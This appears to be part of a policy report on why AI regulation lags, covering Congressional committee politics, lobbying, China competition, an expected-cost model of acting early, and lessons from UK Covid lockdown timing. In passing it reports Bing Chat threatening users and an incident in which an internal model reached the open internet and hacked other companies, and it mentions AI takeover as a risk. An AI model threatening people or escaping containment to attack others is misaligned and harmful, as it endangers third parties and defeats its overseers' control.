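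Governments' lack of access to evidence that companies hold is probably the more important gap. They can close it only by requiring disclosure or persuading companies to cooperate. In November 2026, House members of both parties founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to help Congress understand AI incidents quickly. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the caucus will draw on members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies. Company contacts may help, but they have no duty to reveal anything that embarrasses their employer.

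### Veto points and committee disputes

A veto point is a stage where someone can stop a proposal. Some veto points come long before Congress votes on a bill and the president signs it. The Rio Times' *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026) notes that a committee's chair decides which of the committee's bills reach a vote.

Divided government makes the later stages harder. From January 2027, a Democratic Congress will have to work with a Republican president. Lau and colleagues put the Democrats' majority at 56 seats or more out of 100 in the Senate and at least 259 out of 435 in the House. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, so an AI bill that every Democrat supported would still need about four Republican votes. Overriding a presidential veto would take the votes of roughly 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican House members.

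AI also fits badly into the committee system because it is relevant to nearly everything. Energy and Commerce can claim it because the committee oversees consumer protection and telecommunications. The House science committee also has a claim, and Zoe Lofgren, who expects to lead it, named AI as one of her three legislative priorities in FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*. Other committees cover copyright, banking and the armed forces. Chairs get their influence largely from controlling bills, so each has a reason to keep AI from moving to another committee.

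That seems to have happened in November 2026. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrats' choice for Speaker of the House, had declined to rule out a select panel on AI (a committee that House leaders create for one subject). Some incoming committee leaders then lobbied against the idea to protect their own jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues summarise. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee of both chambers, but on 1 December he lost the Democratic leadership contest to Chuck Schumer, who hadn't taken a position. House leaders still had time to decide. They settle such questions informally after an election, then write the result into the rules the House adopts in January, according to National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026).

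Protecting one's own committee is a poor reason to oppose a select panel, but there are better reasons. Select panels usually can't send legislation to the full House, so the existing committees could still block bills, and the new panel would add more hearings. The House has already tried similar arrangements. The 2024 task force, a Democratic commission on AI announced in December 2025 and the new caucus could all recommend bills, but none could bring one to a vote. A select panel would speed up legislation only if the House gave it real authority over AI bills, and the existing chairs would dislike that most.

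Legislators also disagree about the substance of AI law, and they would do so even in a legislature with a single chamber and one committee. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft AI bill. The three co-chairs of the Democratic House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy refused to support it, writing in the *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026) that it didn't "meet the enormity of the moment". By November Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill she had written with Obernolte, and he had not agreed to the changes. Her new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. It would also require audits and disclosure when AI systems help to build new models.

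Institutions that are usually slow can act quickly on a particular question. The EU postponed parts of the AI Act much faster than it had adopted them. The number of veto points was the same, but more of the people who controlled them wanted the same thing by the same date.

### Lobbying and financial interests

A binding rule on frontier models would impose large costs on a handful of companies, while its benefits would be spread thinly across everyone else. The companies therefore have a stronger reason to pay lobbyists and court politicians than any individual voter has to resist them. Officials also rely on the companies for technical advice, which makes it harder to stay independent of them.

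Critics have found many ties between the Democratic commission on AI and the technology industry. Josh Gottheimer, one of its co-chairs, held shares worth up to tens of millions of dollars in technology companies that wanted to stop states from regulating AI, according to Sludge's *The Democrats' New AI Panel Is Led by Big Tech Allies* (2025). The Revolving Door Project's *Letter to Jeffries on AI Commission Jan 26* (2026) criticized the members' investments, campaign finance and voting records. The group campaigns against corporate influence, so it has its own reasons to look for such ties.

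Shares and donations are a possible motive, but they don't show what a politician would have done without them. The same commission's leaders, including Gottheimer, rejected the bipartisan draft in June with a statement that seemed to complain that it was too weak. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were simply doing what the industry wanted, although they may also have had party reasons for rejecting it.

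The industry's record in Congress is also mixed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The Tech Oversight Project, a critic of large technology companies, called the vote a "stunning" defeat for the industry (*AI Moratorium Defeating Coalition is Already Fighting Back*, 2025). Supporters of the ban tried again that autumn but failed to win over Democrats, and prominent Republicans, including Senators Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn, also objected.

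This suggests that lobbyists find it easier to prevent a law than to pass one. They can block federal regulation at any one veto point, but to override state laws by statute they have to get through all of them, just as safety campaigners do. According to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, after Congress failed to pass the ban, President Trump signed an order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. That was a partial win for opponents of state regulation, because an order can direct government lawyers to sue but cannot repeal a state's law.

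AI companies also disagree with one another, as Amodei's call for a slowdown shows. State laws may make the others more willing to accept national rules, since they would otherwise face many different sets of state rules. Lieu, another of the commission's co-chairs, made this argument by asking the White House and the industry whether they would prefer AI regulation from 17 states or from Congress, according to Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026).

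### Competition with China

Many American politicians fear that strict rules at home would let Chinese companies catch up. Each government might prefer that both countries slow down, but neither wants to go first without some assurance that the other will follow. Congress has mentioned competition whenever it has taken up AI. When Mike Johnson, then Speaker of the House, announced the 2024 task force, he said Congress must "maintain our country's competitive edge". The caucus founded in November 2026 likewise promises to reduce AI's dangers without giving up American leadership.

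The strength of the argument about competition with China depends on the rule. A long pause by American companies alone could use up their lead of some months. Requiring them to report serious incidents, or to let an auditor inspect their records, would delay them far less. Politicians who cite China to oppose every rule ignore this difference. China has also had binding rules on public generative AI services since 2023, though these focus heavily on what content the systems may produce.

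If fear of China came first in US policy, the government would be strictest about selling China the advanced chips that AI companies need. Yet in December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese buyers. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since stopped H200 shipments. Defenders of such sales argue that they keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Even so, the decision is hard to reconcile with the claim that the United States can't accept even the smallest delay to its own developers.

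Rivalry with China holds back limits on American AI developers, but it can also speed up regulation by making limits on exports easier to pass. In November 2026, the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China.

"Slow" may be the wrong word for the Trump administration's response. In January 2025, the month he returned to office, Trump replaced Biden's executive order on AI with one that aimed, according to its title, to remove "barriers to American leadership". The later order against state laws also asked officials to draft a federal framework to replace them. The administration has considered binding limits on developers and mostly decided against them. If policy lag is measured as the time until a rule is enforced, that decision will count as delay, even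 though it was deliberate and came quickly.

### When slowness is useful

Legislative procedures are slow partly by design, though all of these explanations treat delay as a problem to solve. The extra time lets critics find mistakes and lets people who will have to live under a law influence it. For example, the House passed a ban on state AI laws within a much larger budget bill, but the Senate struck it out. By the summer of 2025, a Congress with fewer veto points would have enacted a major AI policy that 99 senators didn't want.

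Lofgren, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, told colleagues that California's governor had vetoed some of the state's AI bills "because they were not appropriate". In the same remarks, published by the House Science Committee Democrats, she argued that Congress should let states experiment while it has no law of its own. State laws allow early action without binding the whole country, and if one state gets a rule wrong, the others can learn from the mistake.

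Consent also helps rules last. A rule that one side imposes quickly often survives only as long as that side stays in power, as Biden's order did. A statute that both parties helped write is much harder to repeal, and companies are more likely to invest in complying if they expect it to last.

These benefits are easy to overstate, because a slow procedure holds back good laws as well as bad ones. Nobody can count the harmful bills that careful scrutiny prevented, or the useful ones that died waiting. Delay also helps only if legislators use it, as the Europeans did when they added rules for general-purpose models to the AI Act. A bill does not improve while two committees argue over which has jurisdiction. As a rough test, a delay was probably wasted if the bill's text, the evidence for it and its support all stayed the same. How long a government can reasonably deliberate then depends on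 how much harm waiting does, which is the subject of the evidence dilemma.

### What more information would change

Misjudged growth is the easiest of these causes to correct. The experiments suggest giving officials a doubling time and having them work through it step by step. For an AI bill, a briefing could estimate the length of task the best models will complete when the bill passes, when its duties begin and when an authority can enforce them. It should include a range and a scenario in which progress slows, since Ge and colleagues may be right.

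Better information would also help with the knowledge gap, but AI companies hold the most useful evidence. Governments need a disclosure law to get it reliably, and a federal one would have to get through the same committees, Senate and president as any other AI bill. California and New York have shown that states can require some disclosure sooner.

The fear of losing to China depends partly on what governments know. They would find it easier to accept limits if they knew how large the American lead was and could check whether Chinese developers were observing limits of their own. This information would have less effect on an administration that opposes binding rules on principle.

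It would do almost nothing about committee disputes or financial interests. A chair who blocks a select panel already knows what is at stake, and so does a company that lobbies against an audit. Facts might influence them indirectly, through voters. Participants in Lammers and colleagues' studies became more willing to support strict measures once they understood how fast the virus was spreading, and politicians respond to voters. But the participants were judging an illness that could reach their homes within weeks, and a chart of AI time horizons might not move anyone as much.

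## When delay costs more than acting on weak evidence

A problem is urgent when delay is costly, so that people end up much worse off if a government acts next year instead of now. Importance is a different matter, since it concerns how much is at stake in total. Haste is a way of acting and alarm is a feeling, and neither shows that a problem is urgent. Each of the four can occur without the others:

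- A permanent store for nuclear waste is important, because it has to work for thousands of years. It isn't urgent, because the waste can sit in steel and concrete casks for decades in the meantime.
- A standards body that takes comments on a trivial technical rule until midnight creates urgency without importance. Anyone who wants a say must write in today, though hardly anything depends on it.
- A minister who rushes out a minor rule on AI homework tools in time for a party conference acts in haste, if two months of consultation would have cost nothing.
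- Microsoft's Bing Chat, an AI assistant for browsing the web, caused alarm in February 2023 when it threatened some of its users. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point out that the chatbot couldn't directly harm anyone.

A problem can also be urgent while everyone stays calm. People who underestimate exponential growth are likely to be calmest about the problems where delay does the most harm.

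### The evidence dilemma

A government that acts early on AI may entrench a measure that doesn't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. Many legislators have not waited. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts more than 1,200 AI bills in American state legislatures in 2025, almost 150 of which became law. The dilemma is hardest for harms that have not yet happened on a large scale, such as an AI-assisted biological attack.

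The argument for acting early on such harms has four premises:

- The harm may be very large.
- It grows while the government waits.
- It is hard to reverse.
- Waiting will not settle the question in time.

Sceptics can accept that an engineered pandemic would be terrible and still question the claim that one may happen. In their book *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that estimating the probability of a disaster from general AI isn't meaningful, because there are no past cases to check the estimate against. But a lack of past cases doesn't make the probability zero. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times without disaster before it broke apart in 1986, and Casper and colleagues note that this record had encouraged engineers to neglect safety warnings. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) suggests deciding without a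 reliable probability by weighing how severe a scenario is, how plausible it is and whether safeguards are available. This is sensible, but a vivid story can seem plausible on very little evidence, so someone still has to set a standard for plausibility.

The harm may also not grow during the wait. It could depend on how widely AI is adopted, which increases more slowly than capability, and progress in capability could also slow. Bengio and colleagues consider a plateau before 2030 plausible, along with continued growth and a dramatic acceleration. Defences also improve as researchers find better safeguards and companies repair their software, so a year's delay makes things worse only if the danger grows faster than the defences.

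Whether a harm is reversible depends on the kind of AI and the kind of harm. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, as OpenAI did in Italy in 2023, but it can't recall one that thousands of people have already downloaded. Some harms, such as deaths, are permanent in either case. Society may also come to depend on a technology, as Collingridge feared, but few organisations depend so heavily on the latest model that they couldn't go back to the previous one.

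### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Economists have studied the last premise most closely, because it depends on how people learn about a new technology. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, a model by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, society learns about the risks over time, and the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually. If the damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, adoption should be slower when the technology improves faster, because a technology that improves quickly can also do more damage if it turns out to be dangerous.

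In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Joshua Gans reaches nearly the opposite conclusion by changing one assumption. If regulators learn about harms only by watching people use AI, delaying adoption also delays the evidence. Faster adoption generally reveals problems sooner, and the case for it is stronger if people can later stop using the system.

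Each model probably fits a different kind of harm. A biased hiring tool produces records that a regulator can examine, and the employer can then stop using it. With an engineered pathogen, the first evidence from real use might be an outbreak.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine both ways of learning. In their model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and nobody knows which. A firm can scale it up but can't scale it back down, and the firm is more willing to take risks than society is, because it captures more of the gains or bears less of the harm. They prove that an "adaptive speed limit" gives the best guaranteed result, whatever the firm privately knows and however willing it is to take risks. This rule caps how far the firm may scale up in each period, and the regulator resets the cap as evidence arrives. The firm pays nothing while it stays under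 the cap and faces a prohibitive penalty above it.

Slowness is valuable in this model because bad news may arrive while the technology is still small. Koh and Sanguanmoo add that it allows time to reduce the danger, for example through safety research. The proof doesn't establish how tight a cap on AI should be, and it assumes that a regulator can see how far each firm has scaled up. Governments that rely on companies' own reports would struggle to see this.

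Climate economists have a similar rule of thumb. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best when scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but acting early is better when learning is slow and the climate could soon pass a tipping point. For AI, the equivalent question is whether evidence about a particular risk will arrive before the harm does.

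### A worked example

Invented numbers can show how much the decision depends on each premise. Suppose a government is considering a safety rule for a risk that has a probability *p* of being real. It can adopt the rule now or wait a year for a study that will settle the question. If the risk is real, waiting adds 50 units of harm. If it isn't, acting now wastes 3 units on pointless compliance. Acting now is better when

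50*p* > 3(1 − *p*)

which simplifies to 53*p* > 3, or *p* above about 5.7%. A government that is 90% sure the risk is unreal should therefore still act. In general, the threshold is *c*/(*h* + *c*), where *h* is the harm that waiting adds and *c* is the waste from acting unnecessarily.

The example's assumption that the study will give a clear answer favors waiting. If the government will know no more in a year than it does today, waiting leaves it with the same decision and adds 50 units of harm if the risk is real.

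It also favors the early rule by assuming that the rule will work and will end once the study shows that nobody needs it. The table relaxes those assumptions.

| Early rule | Harm avoided if the risk is real | Waste if it isn't | Act now if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works, and is easy to repeal | 50 | 3 | 5.7% |
| Prevents only a fifth of the added harm | 10 | 3 | 23% |
| Works, but costs 3 a year and takes ten years to repeal | 50 | 30 | 37.5% |
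| Prevents only a fifth, and takes ten years to repeal | 10 | 30 | 75% |
| Makes the harm worse by 5 | −5 | 3 | Never |

A government that thinks there is a 20% chance the risk is real should adopt only the rule in the top row. A weak rule that is hard to repeal is worse than the table shows, because it can also make a better rule harder to adopt.

Early legal changes can do damage. Gans (2024) cites a finding by Galasso and Luo that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability. This shows that even the prospect of a stricter law can discourage innovation, though patent counts don't measure how many useful implants patients lost.

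It is less clear that AI rules are hard to repeal. Trump revoked Biden's executive order in a day, and the EU postponed its high-risk duties within eight months. *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) says that some rules endure and others "get adjusted as the general political climate changes". Legislators can also plan for revision. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) suggests that public bodies review their AI controls on a fixed cycle, such as every three or six months. A law with an expiry date goes further, because it ends unless the legislature renews it.

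A bigger worry is that the formula can justify almost anything, because anyone can lower the threshold by imagining a worse disaster. If waiting adds 5,000 units of harm instead of 50, the threshold falls to 0.06%. One safeguard is to imagine the rule's own worst effects just as freely. A badly designed rule might delay a cure for a common disease, or help one company or government gain control of the technology. With unlikely catastrophes on both sides, the formula no longer gives an easy answer.

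Governments also have options besides waiting and the full rule. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on companies adopting AI, compares full deployment, waiting, and a limited trial that costs less and leaves the main decision open. A government's equivalent of the trial might be a duty to report serious incidents. Suppose this duty costs 0.5 units whether or not the risk is real, and reveals trouble early enough to cut the added harm from 50 to 20. Its expected cost is then 0.5 + 20*p*, compared with 50*p* for waiting and 3(1 − *p*) for the full rule. The reporting duty has the lowest expected cost when *p* is between about 1.7% and 10.9%. Waiting is better below that range, and the full rule is better above it.

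People also have less need to agree on *p* when a rule imposes little burden. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and someone who puts it at 90% should both support the rule in the top row of the table, but they will disagree about the version that takes ten years to repeal. Campaigners for early action may therefore win more support by proposing rules that impose little burden and are easy to undo than by arguing that disaster is likely.

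### The dispute over "evidence-based AI policy"

Calls for "evidence-based AI policy" multiplied in 2024, while California was debating the safety bill SB 1047. That September, seventeen researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) that scientists understand AI's risks so poorly that a major law might do more harm than good. They concluded that "highly committal policy" should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They cited the AI Act and Biden's order as examples of policy that falls short, because both set thresholds for the computing power used to train a model without solid evidence for the numbers chosen.

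Bommasani and colleagues want researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools such as search engines. They also propose transparency about advanced models, an early-warning system and reports of harm after release. The last of their four milestones is a blueprint that matches possible conditions, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, to policy responses. People who disagree about how likely a condition is could still agree on what to do if it occurs.

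Others appealed to evidence mainly to oppose particular rules. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted regulators to keep to existing law until they understood AI's marginal risks. Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, observed that many who called for evidence were already sceptical of catastrophic risk and opposed to SB 1047.

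Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is a biased sample. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong with Bing Chat. Researchers study what they can measure easily, and many have taken money from the companies that regulation would affect. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* has 17 authors, and five of them, including Meta's vice president of AI research, had industry ties that the article didn't list. They should have disclosed those ties, but the omission doesn't make their argument wrong.

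Casper and colleagues also point to earlier industries that used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 Fred Singer wrote that climate science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action". Casper and colleagues print both statements beside one from Lofgren's letter and ask readers to guess which is which. They end by quoting S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco. Green helped run the company's campaign of delay but later broke with it, and came to see a demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay".

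The similar wording proves less than it seems to, because Casper and colleagues chose dangers that turned out to be real. People who doubt a false alarm also ask for more evidence in the same words. Sceptics said much the same about the fear that mobile phones cause brain tumours, which decades of use have not confirmed. The tobacco case also differs because the industry was denying evidence that existed. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, whereas in 2024 there was little evidence that language models could cause mass casualties.

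A better argument in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* rests on the difference between substantive and process regulation. Substantive rules restrict what a company may make or do, as a ban on a food ingredient does. Process rules require it to examine and document its work, as nutrition labels do. Weak evidence can be a fair reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce the missing evidence. Casper and colleagues propose 15 goals of this kind:

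- Governments would set up institutes to study AI risks and evaluate systems.
- Developers would register their frontier systems and document each system's basic features, internal risk assessments, independent risk assessments, plans to reduce risks, monitoring after release, security measures, computing power and shutdown procedures.
- Authorities would receive these documents in full, and the public would get redacted versions.
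- Courts could compare a defendant's documents with those of other developers.
- The law would also provide for labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers and reports of serious incidents.

They want these duties in law because companies otherwise have a reason not to write dangers down. An engineer's email about a design flaw can help the other side in court, so lawyers advise companies to avoid putting such things in writing.

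Casper and colleagues answer two objections to their list. One is that it would burden developers. They reply that the largest developers have already promised to do much of what it asks for. The other is that reporting leads to stricter rules. They reply that this would happen only if the new information persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence-based policy is meant to work. Both replies are fair for paperwork such as a registration form, but an independent assessment of every frontier system is a much bigger burden.

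A regulator may also struggle to use what it receives. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) describes "information capture", in which companies gain control over a regulator's decisions through the volume and complexity of the information they supply. An agency with few experts could receive all of these documents and understand very little of them, so the government institutes at the top of the list may have to come first.

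The two sides' positions are closer than their slogans. Bommasani and colleagues apply their high standard only to highly committal policy, and in July 2025 all 17 of them, with three other researchers, recommended that governments require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices. California's SB 53 consists largely of process rules. The main question left between the two sides is how much a law can require before it counts as "highly committal".

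### How near is general AI?

Another objection is that policymakers feel rushed because they believe companies that claim to be close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can. In *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, Salvaggio (2025) makes this case by citing an Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence survey of 475 AI researchers, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Salvaggio adds that companies profit from the belief that AGI is near, and that few people agree on what the term means.

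The survey doesn't quite answer the question of timing. It asked whether current methods would be enough, so a researcher who expected a new method next year could have answered "unlikely". It also predates GPT-5, which makes it old for this field. Salvaggio's point about definitions has held up better, and a law that took effect "when AGI arrives" would be nearly impossible to apply.

The evidence for short timelines is uneven too. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a forum post from January 2026, argues that many forecasts rest on stories and improvised models. That criticism is too sweeping now that METR has measured a fast trend for several years, but extending the trend to AGI still takes a lot of guesswork.

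In the worked example, a longer timeline mainly reduces the harm that waiting adds. If dangerous systems are twenty years away, a year's delay might add 2 units of harm instead of 50, which would raise the threshold from 5.7% to 60%. The risk could be just as important as before but much less urgent.

This reasoning doesn't apply to harms that don't require AGI. A model that is good at hacking and mediocre at everything else can still shut down a hospital. Believing that AGI is near doesn't always lead to hasty regulation, either. Salvaggio worries that governments will serve the companies that promise AGI, and will put off work on problems such as climate change in the hope that AGI will solve them.

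### Two answers to a shortage of time

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank known as IFP, published its answer in August 2026, after more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had asked the US government to prepare ways to "pace" automated AI research. IFP found the risks uncertain but serious enough to justify preparation. It proposed five criteria for choosing what to do first:

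- The measure targets only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- It slows the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible, and ideally speeds it up.
- It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely.
- It doesn't systematically put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
- It doesn't create a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

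Meeting the criterion about cost makes a measure low-regret. In the worked example, this reduces the 3 units of waste and may even turn them into a net benefit. For example, better defences against hacking would be worth having even if AI stopped improving tomorrow. The criteria about cautious companies and misuse help prevent early rules that do harm themselves.

IFP says that all 23 of its recommendations meet the criteria, and some clearly do. For example, it wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year, which is tiny next to what companies spend on AI. Tighter controls on chip exports are harder to call low-regret. They cost American companies sales whether or not automated research proves dangerous, and their benefit is clear only to people who already want to hold China back.

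The criteria also favour measures that may be too weak if the risk is real. IFP points out that neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose a recent incident in which an internal model reached the open internet and hacked other companies. It wants Congress to require such reports, but would let companies decide whether to publish most figures on how far they have automated their own research. If Casper and colleagues are right about companies' incentives, the least reassuring figures are the most likely to stay private.

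Miles Brundage's *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy*, written in early 2026, starts from the possibility that the risk is real and little time remains. Brundage used to lead policy research at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, an organisation that promotes audits of AI companies. He thinks governments wasted 2025. SB 53 requires a company to publish a safety policy "even if it's garbage", as he puts it, and nobody outside the company has to check that it follows the policy. Governments also cut public health budgets when they could have been preparing for an AI-assisted pandemic.

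Brundage concludes that the best available result is to remove 80% of the risk with 20% of the effort that slower AI progress would have allowed. The numbers are a slogan rather than an estimate, and he isn't sure even this is possible. He would concentrate on the worst outcomes, such as a biological weapon that kills billions, an AI takeover or a permanent global dictatorship. There are too few qualified auditors to cover hundreds of companies, so he would have them examine a few dozen at most, and only for a narrow set of risks. He considers it more important to be sure about the seventh most capable company than to reach the seventieth.

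Brundage acknowledges that, with these priorities, governments would probably fail to prevent some very bad outcomes, including an unjust economic transition, widespread addiction to AI and terrorist attacks that kill thousands or even millions. Someone who wants policy to follow the evidence could fairly object that his priorities are in the wrong order. Bengio and colleagues report that AI-assisted scams and non-consensual intimate images are already well documented, while the disasters Brundage puts first have never happened. His ranking makes sense only if those disasters would be so much worse, and so much harder to reverse, that they justify acting on weaker evidence.

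IFP and Brundage both support defences against pandemics and hacking, and a government could start on those without deciding who is right about the risk. They differ more on binding rules. Brundage wants strong regulation and outside audits, which cost more and need a higher probability of danger to justify them. IFP mostly wants to build the government's ability to respond later, which also takes time. Brundage hoped that Congress would pass a federal compromise before the November 2026 elections, but it didn't.

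## What pandemic preparedness can and cannot teach AI policy

IFP advises the government to build its ability to respond to an emergency before one happens. Public health specialists call this preparedness, meaning the capacity, plans and legal powers that a government sets up in advance for use in an emergency. Covid-19 tested nearly every country's preparedness within a few months. AI policy has had no comparable test, so people who want governments to prepare for AI often draw on evidence from the pandemic.

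### Britain's lost month

Heather Hallett, a retired judge, chairs the public inquiry into the United Kingdom's handling of the pandemic. Her *Module 2, 2A, 2B, 2C Report* (Hallett, 2025), published that November, examined the decisions of the UK, Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments. In *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, her statement on the findings, she called February 2020 "a lost month". All four governments knew that, in a reasonable worst case, up to 80% of the population would catch the virus. Yet the UK government waited until 16 March to ask people to avoid social contact, and until 23 March to order them to stay at home.

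Poor information explains part of the delay. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, the UK had too few tests to show how far the virus had spread, and the health department gave misleading assurances that the country was ready. It wasn't clear until 13 March that there were several times as many cases as officials had thought. Some advisers were also reluctant to move first. Hugh Pym, the BBC's health editor, reported Hallett's finding that Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, didn't want Britain to be the first country to abandon containment.

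The UK government took about six weeks to recognise the crisis after the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency on 30 January, and another ten days to decide to lock down. It then imposed the lockdown almost immediately, because ministers could use existing public health law. With the AI Act, deciding took most of the time. Hallett notes that the fast route through existing law had drawbacks, since Parliament had less chance to scrutinise the rules and the police found many of them extremely difficult to enforce.

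### What a week's delay cost

Hallett's most quoted finding is that a lockdown one week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave, up to 1 July 2020, by 48%, or about 23,000. The percentage comes from the model in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021). The model groups people by age and stage of infection, and treats hospitals and care homes separately. Knock and colleagues fitted it to data from seven English regions on deaths, tests, hospital beds and antibodies in donated blood, then reran it with the lockdown one week earlier. Estimated first-wave deaths fell from 48,600 to 25,600 (95% credible interval 15,900 to 38,400), so the earlier lockdown could have saved between about 10,000 and 33,000 lives. Locking down a week later than the actual date raised the estimate to 132,800 deaths.

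Simple doubling arithmetic suggests an even larger benefit from acting earlier. Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist who worked on the model, put the doubling time of the epidemic in mid-March at 3.7 to 4.2 days (Ferguson, 2023, *Second Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*). If deaths shrink in proportion to infections, stopping growth a week earlier reduces them by

1 − 2^(−7/*D*)

where *D* is the doubling time in days. That gives 69% for a doubling time of 4.2 days and 73% for one of 3.7.

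A much simpler model than Knock's gives almost the same result. In *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues, 2022), confirmed cases grow by about 21% a day at first and by 6% a day once the voluntary measures take effect, then shrink by 4% a day under lockdown. Moving both sets of measures a week earlier removes seven days of 21% growth, which cuts cases by 74%. Arnold and colleagues assumed a fixed ratio of deaths to confirmed cases, so deaths also fall by 74%, or about 34,000.

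Care homes probably explain much of the difference between the two models. Knock and colleagues found that infections there kept rising during lockdown, because staff and residents can't avoid close contact once an outbreak begins. About 28% of deaths were in care homes. If those deaths had stayed the same while all the others fell by 70%, the total would have dropped by 50%, close to the published figure. But this assumption is extreme. An earlier lockdown would surely have kept the virus out of some homes, so other features of the model must matter too. A smaller first wave also leaves fewer people immune, so the remaining infections spread slightly faster, but Knock and colleagues thought immunity played a minimal role in ending the actual first wave.

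The benefit of acting earlier also depends on which measures are brought forward. Hallett's executive summary credited the 23,000 fewer deaths to an earlier lockdown, but the modellers had also brought the voluntary measures forward by a week. The Office for Statistics Regulation checked this with Ferguson and corrected the summary's impression in its February 2026 letter to the Inquiry, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*. On Arnold and colleagues' growth rates, moving the lockdown alone would remove seven days of 6% growth and cut cases by only about a third. Most of the benefit would have come from asking people to stay apart sooner.

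The watchdog also objected to the executive summary's claim that modelling had "established" the figure. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, accepted that the word was too definitive. He kept the finding on timing, which he said rested on all the evidence and not on one model.

Simon Wood, a statistician at the University of Edinburgh, doubts the model. *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* (Wood, 2021) uses the dates of deaths to estimate when people were infected, and finds that fatal infections were probably falling before the full lockdown. *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?* (Wood and Wit, 2021) rebuilds Knock and colleagues' model and disputes its conclusion that only full lockdowns brought the reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects, below one. If Wood is right, voluntary measures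 had already brought infections down, and the lockdown saved fewer lives than Hallett believes. But a week of unchecked growth before those measures would still have led to many more deaths, so his work weakens the case for lockdown much more than the case for acting early.

The 48% also covers only the first few months. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* points out that Hallett doesn't claim that the UK's total death toll, 227,000 by 2023, would have been lower. Knock and colleagues warn that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the government had also acted sooner in the autumn, when it was late again. Welsh ministers also delayed, receiving advice to tighten restrictions on 5 October but waiting until 23 October. Scotland kept cases lower with quick local measures and avoided a national lockdown that autumn.

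None of these estimates counts the harm that restrictions do. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse told a committee of the UK Parliament that the modelling looked at "only one side of the equation" and left out the damage to schooling, mental health, other medical care and the economy. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (Wood, Wit and colleagues, 2024) roughly estimates the cost of each year of life saved. It subtracts recorded deaths from the half-million that modellers had predicted under minimal restrictions, which leaves at most about 300,000 lives saved. At ten years of life each, that is 3 million years. If the restrictions cost £1 trillion, each year of life cost about £330,000, 11 times what the health service normally accepts for a new drug.

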